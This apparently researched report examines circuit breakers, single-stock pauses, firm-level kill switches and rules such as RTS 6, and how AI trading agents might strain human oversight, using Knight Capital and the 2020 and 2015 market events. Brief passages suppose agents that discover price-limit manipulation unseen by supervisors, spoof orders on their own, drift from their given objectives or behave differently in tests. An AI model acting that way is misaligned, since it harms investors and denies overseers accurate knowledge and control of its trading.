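None of these studies tested AI trading agents, so we have to infer the agents' likely effect from the models. An agent can know the rule exactly, track the distance to the trigger all day and perhaps estimate the chance of a halt better than its owner could. Better estimates would make markets calmer up to a point.

In the invented example, each of 1,000 holders sells if they think the chance of a halt is above 12%. Suppose the true chance is 10%. If the holders are people whose guesses spread evenly from 0% to 20%, 400 of them sell for no good reason, while agents that all estimate the chance correctly don't sell. If the true chance rises to 13%, the people's guesses spread from 3% to 23% and 550 of them sell, compared with all 1,000 agents.

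So accurate agents would avoid much of the needless selling but do the rest of the selling at the same time. Breeden's worry about agents responding alike to the same trigger applies here even if every agent reasons well. An agent that expects the others to sell at 12% also has a reason to sell at 11%, and an agent that expects this has a reason to sell even earlier. But the sharp jump depends on the agents having the same estimates and costs of waiting. Real agents might spread out their selling more, given the differences that Adoni found between models.

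The magnet effect also depends on borrowing. In the model by Chen and his co-authors, the optimist sells because he can't carry debt through a closure. An agent investing its owner's savings without borrowing has no debt to carry, and if the owner doesn't need the cash that day, a 15-minute wait does little harm. A market of such agents might show hardly any magnet effect. Agents trading with borrowed money for hedge funds would be more worrying.

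Slow agents may not have time to rush to sell before a halt. On 9 March 2020 the halt came so soon after the opening that an agent needing 240 seconds per decision would have made only one. But such an agent could prepare by placing a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. If many agents chose a level just above the one that triggers a halt, their orders would execute together and could cause the halt they were trying to avoid.

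Large traders may reason differently from small ones. A small seller can ignore her own effect on the chance of a halt, but an agent controlling a large position would have to consider it and might hold back to keep the market open. Sifat and Mohamad describe some evidence that well-informed traders do this. Other large traders might want the price to reach the limit. In *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) found that large investors in China push shares up to the daily price limit and sell them the next day at a profit. An agent told only to make money could plausibly discover the same strategy, and its supervisor might see only a series of successful trades.

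The magnet effect would hurt human oversight even if it didn't change prices much in the end. A supervisor who fears a halt has to decide what to do before it starts, when prices are moving fastest and she knows least. The halt gives her 15 minutes to think, but only after she or her agent has already made the decision.

### Replies and other triggers

Defenders of pauses can accept much of this and still want a halt. Kodres thinks that even if traders are unlikely to change their minds during a pause, some might, and the break may attract new buyers. The harm from selling before a halt then has to be weighed against the benefit of buying after it. Li and Yao (2023) found something like this trade-off in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, where the halts they studied worsened trading conditions at first but helped to stabilise the market.

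Whether a halt backfires also depends on what caused the fall. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which erroneous orders drove down a share's price, and found that a halt limited the fall. That result applies to mistakes in single shares. The paper also cites earlier work in which a halt tied to an index led traders to sell sooner as the index approached its limit. An AI agent that malfunctions while trading one share is closer to the first case, and other traders have less time to anticipate a halt when one sudden error causes the fall.

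Another reply is to change the trigger. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, modelled a price that responds to investors' expectations of a halt, and found that the mere existence of a circuit breaker produced a magnet effect. In the model, a halt triggered by volatility instead of price added less volatility. One likely reason is that steady selling always brings a price trigger closer but doesn't necessarily make prices more volatile. A price that falls 0.1% a minute reaches a 7% limit in little more than an hour, but it might never set off a volatility trigger.

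A volatility trigger could weaken oversight by missing an AI agent that was steadily selling by mistake. It also doesn't rule out a magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad discuss a proposed warning measure that estimates how much recent trading comes from better-informed traders. If a high reading could stop the market, traders who saw the reading rise would hurry to trade, and their orders could push it higher. AI agents would probably learn to track a new measure quickly if exchanges published it.

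Chen would rather have regulators look for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly, and set any price limit in proportion to how much prices normally move. In later work, Subrahmanyam favoured letting officials decide when to stop trading, partly because traders can't plan around officials' decisions as easily as a fixed threshold. AI agents would also find those decisions harder to anticipate. But officials would have to decide while trading continued, without the extra time that a halt is supposed to provide.

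## The case for controls inside firms and agents

Someone who sets a trading limit the night before doesn't have to decide anything while prices are falling. If an AI trading agent may hold at most $50,000 of any one share, the broker's software can reject an order that would exceed that limit before the order reaches the exchange, whatever the share's price is doing. A circuit breaker acts only after a price has moved a long way, and a market-wide halt stops everyone, including traders whose systems are working properly.

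People who prefer controls inside firms and agents see market pauses as late and blunt. They want people to exercise judgement beforehand by choosing limits, installing kill switches and deciding which events should trigger an automatic response. This approach gives up some understanding for speed, since software can enforce a limit without anyone knowing why an agent reached it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

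The SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a firm that executed orders for retail brokers, describes what can happen without such a limit. In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy new software onto one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm lost over $460 million.

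Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

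A halt might have helped by giving Knight's staff time to find the fault. But nothing that morning triggered a market-wide halt, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, and its trades largely cancelled out in any index. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own.

The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to any control that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading in about a second, before anyone had found the fault.

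Knight's error was so large that almost any limit would have caught it. An AI trading agent that misreads the news might place orders of a sensible size in the wrong shares, and could lose its owner money for weeks without breaching a position limit. A loss limit would catch that eventually, but only after the owner had lost the full amount the limit allowed.

### What the law requires of trading firms

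The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, already required Knight to have better controls. According to *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, any broker with access to an exchange must check its own and its customers' orders before they go out. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. The rule requires checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and reject duplicates and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake.

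Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million. The rule had been in force for about a year when the loss occurred, so a legal duty to have limits evidently doesn't guarantee that a firm connects them.

Unlike the US rule, the European Union's equivalent mentions a kill switch. RTS 6, a technical standard that has applied since 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The kill switch can't undo completed trades. Cancelling waiting orders also doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new ones, so the firm needs a way to disconnect the program too.

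RTS 6 covers part of that gap with a throttle. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch it off, pausing the agent until a designated member of staff decides to turn it back on. Staff must also receive alerts within five seconds of a problem, but Knight's positions grew by about $12 million in five seconds.

### Who controls a private customer's agent

Neither rule regulates ordinary private customers, so both reach a customer's agent only through a broker. The US rule reaches these agents fairly clearly, because FINRA counts individuals among the customers it covers and holds the broker legally responsible for all trading under the broker's identifier. If an agent with $1,700 in its account tries to buy a million dollars' worth of shares, the broker should block the order before it reaches an exchange.

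But these checks don't test whether a trade is sensible or whether a person has looked at it. Many retail brokers pass orders to wholesale firms, as they did to Knight, and a wholesaler that applies the checks may not know that an agent chose the trade. RTS 6 requires a kill function that covers clients' orders, but the rule is harder to apply here because a broker that only passes on the decisions of a customer's agent may not count as trading by algorithm.

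Brokers have added their own protections. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that Robinhood confines an agent's trading to a separate account, which holds only the money the customer puts there. None of the broker services covered in Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* lets an agent deposit or withdraw money. These arrangements protect the rest of a customer's savings even if nobody is watching. They do much less to help the customer stop bad trades inside the account, and Robinhood's disclosures warn that agents' strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

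A firm has more reason to build good controls if it has to pay when they fail. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are solely responsible for how they build their agents and what the agents do. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had seemed to put more of the burden on firms in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, when he said that they "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". But a broker may supply the account, another company the model, and the customer the permission to trade. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 2026 post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, asks which of them has deployed the agent.

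Intent is another problem. US law prohibits spoofing, placing an order intending to cancel it before it trades. LexBlog points out that if an agent starts doing this by itself, it is unclear whose intent counts. The owner may not know, and the broker may see only a series of cancelled orders.

Some members of Congress want the SEC to settle these questions. On 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent Atkins a letter with 13 questions (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and whether the SEC had studied herding by agents with similar training.

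The letter asked for answers by 31 July. By 13 August, elmerdata.ai had found no public reply, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have answered privately, and it had no obligation to answer because the letter was a request from members of the minority party.

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules. Finance Magnates reported in June that none had written rules specifically for AI agents trading retail accounts. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) gives generative AI its own section for the first time. It advises firms considering AI agents to log the agents' actions, restrict what they can do and define how people will oversee them, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, warns brokers and advisers that using agents without meaningful human review could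 break existing rules. That advice is mainly for firms that run agents themselves, so it gives less guidance about agents that customers bring.

The US futures regulator is still collecting views. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has asked the industry for suggestions and promised a "grounded" approach, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

### When people can't keep up

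Breeden doubts that a person can stay in the loop for every action an agent takes, but she doesn't choose between controls inside agents and controls on the market. The Bank of England's simulation work, which includes Project Logos, could explore both. One possibility is to build public policy goals into agents' objectives. An agent designed to pursue orderly markets as well as profit might sell more slowly in a crash. Its owner would bear the cost of that restraint, though, and Breeden also warns that agents' objectives could drift from the ones people gave them.

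The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run the AI Consortium, a group from finance, technology and universities. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members discussed how agents may act so quickly that they challenge escalation, kill switches and circuit breakers alike. Escalation means passing a problem up to someone with the authority to deal with it. If a junior trader needs four minutes to reach a manager who can stop an agent, and the agent trades every ten seconds, it will make 24 more trades in the meantime.

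Giving the junior trader the switch would solve that problem, but a junior employee may well hesitate to use it if it could cause wider disruption. Some members worried that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI posed new risks compared with older trading algorithms, though members noted that AI systems don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. These are the members' views and don't indicate Bank policy.

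Firms can save time by planning their response before anything fails. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a working group's proposal for this. A firm would identify the type of failure, look for the signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis and apply a control defined in advance. People would still have to diagnose the failure, but they wouldn't have to invent a remedy while the agent was trading.

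Hong Kong's securities regulator puts more emphasis on keeping people involved. Srinivasan (2026), in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, reports that the regulator's planned guidance will preserve human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow. The difference from Breeden's position may be smaller than it sounds, because people can oversee a workflow without approving each trade.

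### A crisis in minutes

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada study crises across the whole financial system. They model how institutions choose whether to run or stay when a shock hits. An institution that runs sells assets, calls in loans and withdraws cash from the market. One that stays either does nothing or buys what others are selling. An institution has more reason to run if it expects the others to run.

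In an invented example, a bank holds assets worth $100 if nobody sells. If it alone sells, it gets $95. If everyone else sells, it gets $85 on average by selling too, while its assets fall to $75 if it keeps them. The bank's best choice therefore depends on what it expects others to do, and it does better by selling if it thinks the chance that everyone else will sell is above one in three.

AI would speed up such a run because it processes and acts on news quickly. It could also make institutions behave more alike, since a few vendors would probably supply most of the models. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that a crisis could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. AI systems would tend to absorb small shocks, making ordinary days calmer, but rare crises would become worse. A central bank that watched everyday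 volatility might then conclude that AI had made markets safer.

Central banks usually decide case by case whether to provide emergency cash. Danielsson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, imagines a bank's AI acting before the bank's chief executive can phone the central bank's governor. He and Uthemann want central banks to commit to providing cash automatically when market indicators reach set levels.

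In the example, suppose this support stops the assets from falling below $90. The bank now keeps $90 if it stays through a general run, and gets $92.50 on average if it runs with the others. Running is better only if the bank thinks a general run is more than two-thirds likely. The promise of support can therefore prevent a run without the central bank spending anything.

A published trigger for support works in the opposite direction to the magnet effect, because it makes waiting safer. But institutions may take bigger gambles if they expect a rescue. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest limiting this risk by agreeing beforehand what collateral institutions must provide.

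They also want authorities to have their own AI, linked directly to the AI systems of the firms they supervise. A central bank could ask those systems how they would respond if bond prices fell by 5%. If most would sell, the bank could work on preventing the sell-off before prices fell. In a crisis, the authority's AI could test possible responses in the same way and carry out the best one, automatically or under human supervision. This works only if the systems' answers match how they would actually behave, and Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests.

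Danielsson and Uthemann warn that trading halts may prove inadequate against AI, which is a milder claim than that halts backfire. A halt in share trading would also leave banks free to call in loans. In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) discuss a kill switch that would suspend an AI system much as exchanges suspend trading in a crash. They suspect it would be less workable than authorities think, because it might not be clear how the financial system would function without a key AI system. This doubt applies to one of the main controls inside firms as much as to anything an exchange does.

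The prediction of a crisis in minutes is theoretical and assumes that AI is a rational maximiser. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the losses and inconsistent decisions in the contests Adoni reported. The predicted crisis is also a different danger from the runaway algorithm at Knight. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists a runaway algorithm among the problems that matter but don't threaten the whole system.

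Officials would choose the triggers for automatic support months or years before a crisis, and the support would then carry out their decisions without requiring anyone to understand the crisis as it happened. Danielsson and Uthemann accept this because they think waiting for a person could make the crisis worse. An AI system has more reason to run early if it expects a slow rescue.

### What no single firm can see

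The main objection to relying on controls inside firms is that agents can cause trouble together without any of them breaking a limit. Suppose 150,000 agents at ten brokers read the same false report, and each buys $1,000 of a small company's shares. Every order is modest and every account can pay for it. Each broker sees about $15 million of buying and may notice something odd, but it can't see that the other nine are receiving the same orders and that the market has to absorb $150 million in total.

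Limits that are sensible for each firm can also combine badly. Suppose a wave of selling will cost ten market makers $9.5 million in total, shared equally among those still trading. Each would lose $950,000, which is within its $1 million limit. If one firm's kill switch takes it out of the market halfway through, the other nine have to absorb its share of the remaining losses. Each would then lose slightly more than $1 million, so all nine reach their limits and withdraw before the selling ends. This leaves no market makers to buy, even though every control worked as its firm intended.

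The Consortium's working group on contagion similarly wanted supervisors to move from asking whether individual firms can use AI safely to asking whether the wider system can observe, test and contain what the AI does. According to the Bank of England, the group thought some problems could spread within minutes, for example after an outage at a shared AI provider. Others might build up slowly through similar errors at many firms and become visible only when someone compared errors across firms.

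In the United States, the consolidated audit trail already records share orders across brokers and exchanges. But firms have until the next morning to report, so the trail is much more useful for investigating a crash than for interrupting one. A supervisor who wanted to use firms' kill switches to stop herding would need that information within minutes and would have to know which agents to stop.

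A single-stock pause needs none of this information, because it responds to the price that all the orders produce together. If 150,000 agents pushed up the small company's share price quickly enough, trading would stop at every broker at once. The agents' owners would then have five minutes to check the report and withdraw their orders. They would need to be awake and have a kill switch that worked before the reopening auction.

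## Evidence from pauses in single stocks

Trading in a single stock stops far more often than trading in the whole market, so researchers have thousands of cases to study. But a pause starts only after a stock's price has moved sharply, and that stock would probably have had a volatile hour even without the pause. Comparing that hour with an ordinary one makes almost any pause look harmful.

Comparing the minutes after a pause with the minutes before it has the opposite fault. A pause begins when the price is moving unusually fast, and extreme movement tends to die down by itself. If volatility was going to halve over the next ten minutes anyway, a pause with no effect will seem to have halved it.

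### Finding a fair comparison

Researchers cannot observe what a paused share would have done without the pause, so they compare it with similar price moves that no pause interrupted. Suppose a share's volatility, on some scale, rises from 20 an hour before a pause to 80 just after trading resumes, while in similar moves without a pause it rises from 20 to 50. A rise of 30 would have happened anyway, so the pause may have caused the other 30. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on a close match. If the paused shares had worse news, the news caused some of the extra 30.

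Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared halts with "pseudohalts", periods without a halt that matched the real ones on time of day, length and the size of the share's move relative to the market. On the first full trading day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but volume stayed high into the third day.

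Press coverage explained part of the difference, but Lee and colleagues still found a separate effect of halts after controlling for it. They couldn't control for the judgement of the exchange's staff, who decided when to call these halts. Two shares can both be down 6% at noon when only one of the companies is about to announce a merger. If staff tended to halt that company's shares, they would have traded more heavily afterwards with or without the halt. These halts could also last for hours, so the results may not apply to automatic five-minute pauses.

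### Automatic pauses on Nasdaq

US exchanges introduced automatic single-stock pauses after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices, according to the SEC staff paper *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). The original rule paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The Limit Up-Limit Down plan began to replace it in April 2013.

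Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, collected all 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014. They analysed only 195, because many shares traded too thinly to measure and they excluded any pause that came less than two hours before another. For comparison, they found 1,755 occasions, about nine for each analysed pause, when the same shares had moved more than 5% in five minutes between January 2009 and May 2010, before the pause rule existed.

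After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after the comparison moves, and the difference lasted around 30 minutes. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept, was about 20% wider for the next hour. If the spread would otherwise have been 10 cents, buying and then selling 1,000 shares would have cost an extra $20. Before the pause began, volatility was already higher and spreads were already wider than in the comparison moves, which fits the magnet effect.

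Until April 2013, however, a share had to move 10% to trigger a pause, while a move of just over 5% was enough to enter the comparison group. Larger moves probably bring more volatility whether or not trading stops, so the pause may not explain all of the doubling in volatility.

Hautsch and Horvath also found benefits. Pauses tended to break the price trend, with more buying after falls and more selling after rises than in the comparison moves. Their explanation is that a rule that will soon stop trading can encourage people to offer to buy a falling share even before a pause begins, because it limits their risk of dealing with a seller who knows more or reacts faster. This is roughly the reverse of the model by Chen and colleagues, in which investors who think shares are cheap start selling as a halt approaches.

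Traders seem to have placed serious orders during the pauses. They eventually cancelled about 70% of these orders, compared with over 80% in normal trading, and they cancelled only 30% to 50% of them before trading resumed.

Because Nasdaq's records show orders arriving during a pause, Hautsch and Horvath could calculate the price those orders implied at each moment. They compared it with the first price after the pause that held for ten minutes without a clear trend. When a share had risen sharply, the implied price matched this later price on average within a minute. In similar rises without a pause, the price had still not finished adjusting after three and a half minutes.

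When a share had fallen, however, a pause could improve little, because falling prices in the comparison group reached their stable level almost at once. The evidence for better price discovery therefore comes from rises, although most arguments for pauses are about falls. The calculation also left out 37 pauses because no stable price appeared in the following hour, and those pauses may well have helped least.

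Because prices settled so quickly, Hautsch and Horvath concluded that having a pause rule matters more than the length of the pause, and suggested that pauses could be shorter. But every pause in their sample lasted five minutes, so they couldn't test a shorter one. A price can also settle before the people responsible for moving it understand what happened. Other traders may agree on a share's value within a minute, when the supervisor of the AI agent that was selling it has only just opened the agent's log. Cutting the pause to one minute might do the market very little harm but remove most of the time the supervisor had to investigate.

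Hautsch and Horvath also found that after a pause, a share's price moved less closely with the market and with the shares of other companies in its industry. They suggest that trading programs may react to a pause quite differently from human traders, and may treat paused shares differently from the rest. They didn't test this, and their data end in 2014, long before AI trading agents.

### Do pauses prevent extreme prices?

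A pause rule might do most of its good on days when no pause occurs. Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak tested this using the SEC's staged introduction of single-stock pauses, during which some US shares had the rule and others didn't. They found that extreme price moves became rarer and less severe in shares with the rule. Traders with valuable information traded less before the price got near the trigger, because a pause would have kept them from using what they knew. Market makers then offered more liquidity. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, describes the study.

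The drawback, according to Hautsch and Horvath's summary of the same research, was that prices under-reacted. If bad news makes a share worth $85 instead of $100, a price that stops falling at $90 looks less extreme, but anyone who buys at that price pays $5 too much.

Brogaard and Roshak found no sign of a magnet effect, while Hautsch and Horvath did. Both results could partly reflect the rule preventing milder moves, so that only the more turbulent stocks trigger pauses. If ten stocks would have moved violently without the rule, and it prevents the four mildest moves, the six that still trigger a pause will be more turbulent on average than the original ten. A researcher who looks only at those six will think the rule has made matters worse, even if the pauses themselves change nothing. It is unclear how much of the doubling in volatility this explains.

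The Limit Up-Limit Down rule has been less successful at reducing erroneous trades. Moise and Flaherty used cancelled trades as a rough count of erroneous ones and found no overall reduction when the rule replaced the earlier pauses. They also found that after a pause, prices tended to return to within the limits that had applied before it, which suggests that many pauses came from a brief shortage of orders rather than a lasting change in the share's value.

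Pausing trading for a few minutes is a sensible response to a shortage of orders because it lets them build up again, but it is less useful as an alarm. A person who investigates such a pause may find no news and no faulty agent, and may take the next one less seriously. In the period of less than four months that Moise and Flaherty examined most closely, pauses occurred every day among smaller companies' shares, compared with 18% of days among large companies' shares and heavily traded funds. One share in Hautsch and Horvath's full list paused 107 times in a year. Error emails went unread at Knight Capital, and a supervisor might similarly ignore a pause after seeing a hundred of them.

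### Calmer trading in Europe

The ESMA researchers, Guillaumie and colleagues, reached a more favorable conclusion about volatility. They recorded 8,896 circuit breakers in 3,360 shares and funds on 20 European trading venues between April and December 2016. Pauses averaged about four minutes on most venues, though one in Milan lasted 50 minutes. Volatility was lower in the ten minutes after a pause than in the ten minutes before it, but showed no clear change in the first two minutes.

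Spreads widened by an average of 0.034% of the share's price in the first two minutes and 0.008% over the full ten. Buying €10,000 of shares and selling them again would therefore cost about €3.40 more in the first two minutes, or about 80 cents more on average over the full ten.

This was a before-and-after comparison without a proper control group, as Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the calm would probably have come without the pauses. They considered using price moves that almost triggered a pause as a comparison, but only about half the venues publish their triggers. The missing control group doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the Nasdaq study, however, because volatility in that study rose further from just before a pause to just after it. European pauses also work differently. For example, their auctions typically end at a random moment, so traders can't wait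 until the last second to show their orders.

The European results on price accuracy are modest but encouraging. In large companies' shares, prices overshot before the pause, and on average only about 80% of the move lasted. The auction that ended the pause resolved roughly 30% of the remaining uncertainty about the price, compared with 12% for ordinary midday auctions. Most of the correction happened after trading resumed.

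To get clean measurements, the researchers had excluded pauses within ten minutes of another in the same share and pauses near the start or end of the day. This removed about half the sample, including many of the pauses that matter most in a crisis. So they looked separately at 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the European Union. Of the 1,250 pauses that day, 658 came in quick succession. After a run of these pauses, volatility was lower and spreads were narrower by an average of 0.6% of the share's price.

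The pauses probably don't explain all of this. For a share that was paused several times, Guillaumie and colleagues compared the market before the first pause with the market after the last one, so the first shock of the result had more time to pass.

Research on Malaysia, which did use near misses, found the opposite for crises. The exchange there stopped shares from trading more than 30% away from the previous close. Sifat and Mohamad's *Ex-post effects of circuit breakers in crisis and calm markets* compared shares that hit the limit between 1994 and 2017 with shares that moved at least 25% without reaching it. In calm periods, the upper limit reduced volatility without disturbing trading much, and the lower limit had mixed results. During the crises of 1997–98 and 2008, the limits did badly on almost every measure, especially for falling shares. A daily limit is harsher than a five-minute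 pause, but the difference between calm and crisis is a reason not to rely on averages from quiet months.

### When one pause disturbs another market

A pause on one trading venue can affect trading on others. Many European shares trade on several venues, and a pause on the main exchange doesn't necessarily stop trading elsewhere. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the other venues dried up anyway, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a new price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. An AI agent that checks only whether a venue is open would miss it, and might sell into a market with hardly any buyers.

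The effects on other companies' shares are less consistent. The ESMA paper cites a study of the London market in which pauses after sharp falls worsened trading in the paused share but helped stop the disruption from spreading to other shares. It also cites a US study that found pauses shifted volume and volatility to shares that were still trading.

Exchange-traded funds are especially exposed to pauses in single stocks. Such a fund holds a basket of investments, often shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Market makers keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, so they need to know what the basket is worth. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy selling overnight, they often didn't know what the baskets were worth.

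The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes into the session, it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed, according to the SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. By 9:45 it had opened 86%. Other exchanges were already trading the unopened shares without an NYSE opening price to guide them.

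Suppose a fund was worth $100 at the last close. A market maker has reliable prices for 60% of its holdings, which haven't moved. The other 40% may be unchanged or down by as much as 15%, so the fund could be worth anything from $94 to $100. A cautious market maker will bid less than $94, and a seller who uses a market order will get that price, however low it is.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites an SEC note that counted 1,278 trading pauses that day. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds, accounted for 1,058 of them. Those pauses occurred in 327 products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of products had none. According to Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, 60% of the pauses came when prices were rising from their lows, so in those cases the rule was interrupting a recovery.

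The reopening process made this worse. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many of these funds, restricted the reopening price to a narrow range. The limit slowed the rebound and may have caused further delays. The head of one brokerage firm told an SEC committee that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. An auction with few orders is likely to produce a poor price, which makes another pause more likely when trading resumes.

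The best comparison from that morning is between three large funds that track the S&P 500. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) shows that two of them followed S&P 500 futures fairly closely, with spreads about six times their usual width. The third, run by iShares, paused twice, and its price moved far from those of the other two. Between the pauses, its spread reached more than 250 times its usual width. Options on funds that paused also went longer without firm prices than options on other funds, even after allowing for the time trading was stopped.

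Since the three funds held nearly the same shares, late openings can't explain why only one of them went so badly wrong. The pauses may not explain it either, because something had already moved the iShares fund's price far enough to trigger the first pause. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds with the largest drops in waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest drops. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq-listed share had opened on time. The pauses didn't start the disorder, but they probably prolonged it in some funds.

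A person supervising agents that morning would have had little chance to use the pauses one at a time, because several five-minute pauses would have overlapped. Of the 231 paused funds that Gerig and Murphy studied in detail, 180 first paused within 15 minutes of the open, even though the price limits were then twice as wide as later in the day.

Missing prices also kept the market-wide halt from starting. The S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for any NYSE-listed stock that hadn't yet opened for trading. The official index fell 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8% and the fund's holdings fell 8% at live prices. With live prices, the index would have passed the 7% trigger. An AI agent that valued a fund from each share's last official price could make the same mistake, and its supervisor would need to know which prices were three days old.

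### Four results from one pause

These studies seem to conflict largely because they measure different things. In a hypothetical example, bad news cuts a share's value from $100 to $92. Without a pause, panic selling takes the price to $84 before it recovers to $92 ten minutes later, and the spread is 10 cents. With a pause, trading stops at $95 and reopens at $93. The price then jumps between $91 and $94 for half an hour, and the spread is 12 cents.

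The pause has prevented the most extreme price and brought the share close to its real value sooner, but it has also made the next half hour more volatile and trading more expensive. Researchers could therefore judge the same pause a success or a failure, depending on whether they measured only the lowest price or only volatility after the reopening.

For human oversight, the extreme price usually matters most. If an agent is about to sell 1,000 shares by mistake, stopping it during the pause could save its owner $8,000, the loss from selling at $84 and buying back at $92. The wider spread would add only about $10 to the cost of buying back 1,000 shares already sold. An owner who doesn't stop the agent may still get a better price at the reopening. But if the agent then makes 100 trades of that size in the next half hour, the wider spread costs about $1,000.

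## Evidence from market-wide halts

US exchanges have stopped the whole market on only five days since they adopted market-wide halts in 1988: one in October 1997 and four in March 2020. The effects of these halts are also harder to judge than those of single-stock pauses, because no other stocks keep trading for comparison. Researchers have to use other days, when the news was different, or compare the minutes after the halt with the minutes before it.

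### October 1997

In 1997 the triggers were falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Share prices had risen so far that these were much smaller percentage falls than the exchanges had planned for in 1988. On Monday 27 October, as investors worried about turmoil in Asian economies, the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.5%, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index was down 550 points, which ended trading for the day 30 minutes early. On Tuesday it regained 337 of the 554 points it had lost.

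Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, studied the orders for 100 New York shares. The Dow had come within six points of the trigger at 1:59 p.m. and turned back, so they could compare the half hours before this near miss and before the halt with a half hour when the index was further away. In the last nine minutes before both the near miss and the halt, traders cancelled unusually large buy orders, which they had not done in the comparison half hour. Sell orders grew too, but similar bursts of selling had occurred when the index was further from the trigger. If there was a magnet effect, it came at least partly from buyers withdrawing.

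Few buyers came back during the halt. Traders placed 720 limit orders to buy the 100 stocks, about half as many as on the comparison days. By the end of the halt, 15 of the stocks had no buy limit orders waiting, up from four when trading stopped. Under Greenwald and Stein's argument, buyers should have returned. But Goldstein and Kavajecz couldn't tell whether traders had chosen to wait or didn't know that they could place orders during a halt.

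SEC staff interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokerage firms and three large fund groups. Most firms had waited for the halt to end, and the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) called the halt "benign but of little utility". The traders were more critical of the 550-point trigger, which would close the market early. Nearly all thought the prospect of an early close had sped up selling after the reopening, when large companies' shares fell 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the halt. The SEC staff were less sure that it had, because prices didn't fall steadily faster as the index neared the trigger.

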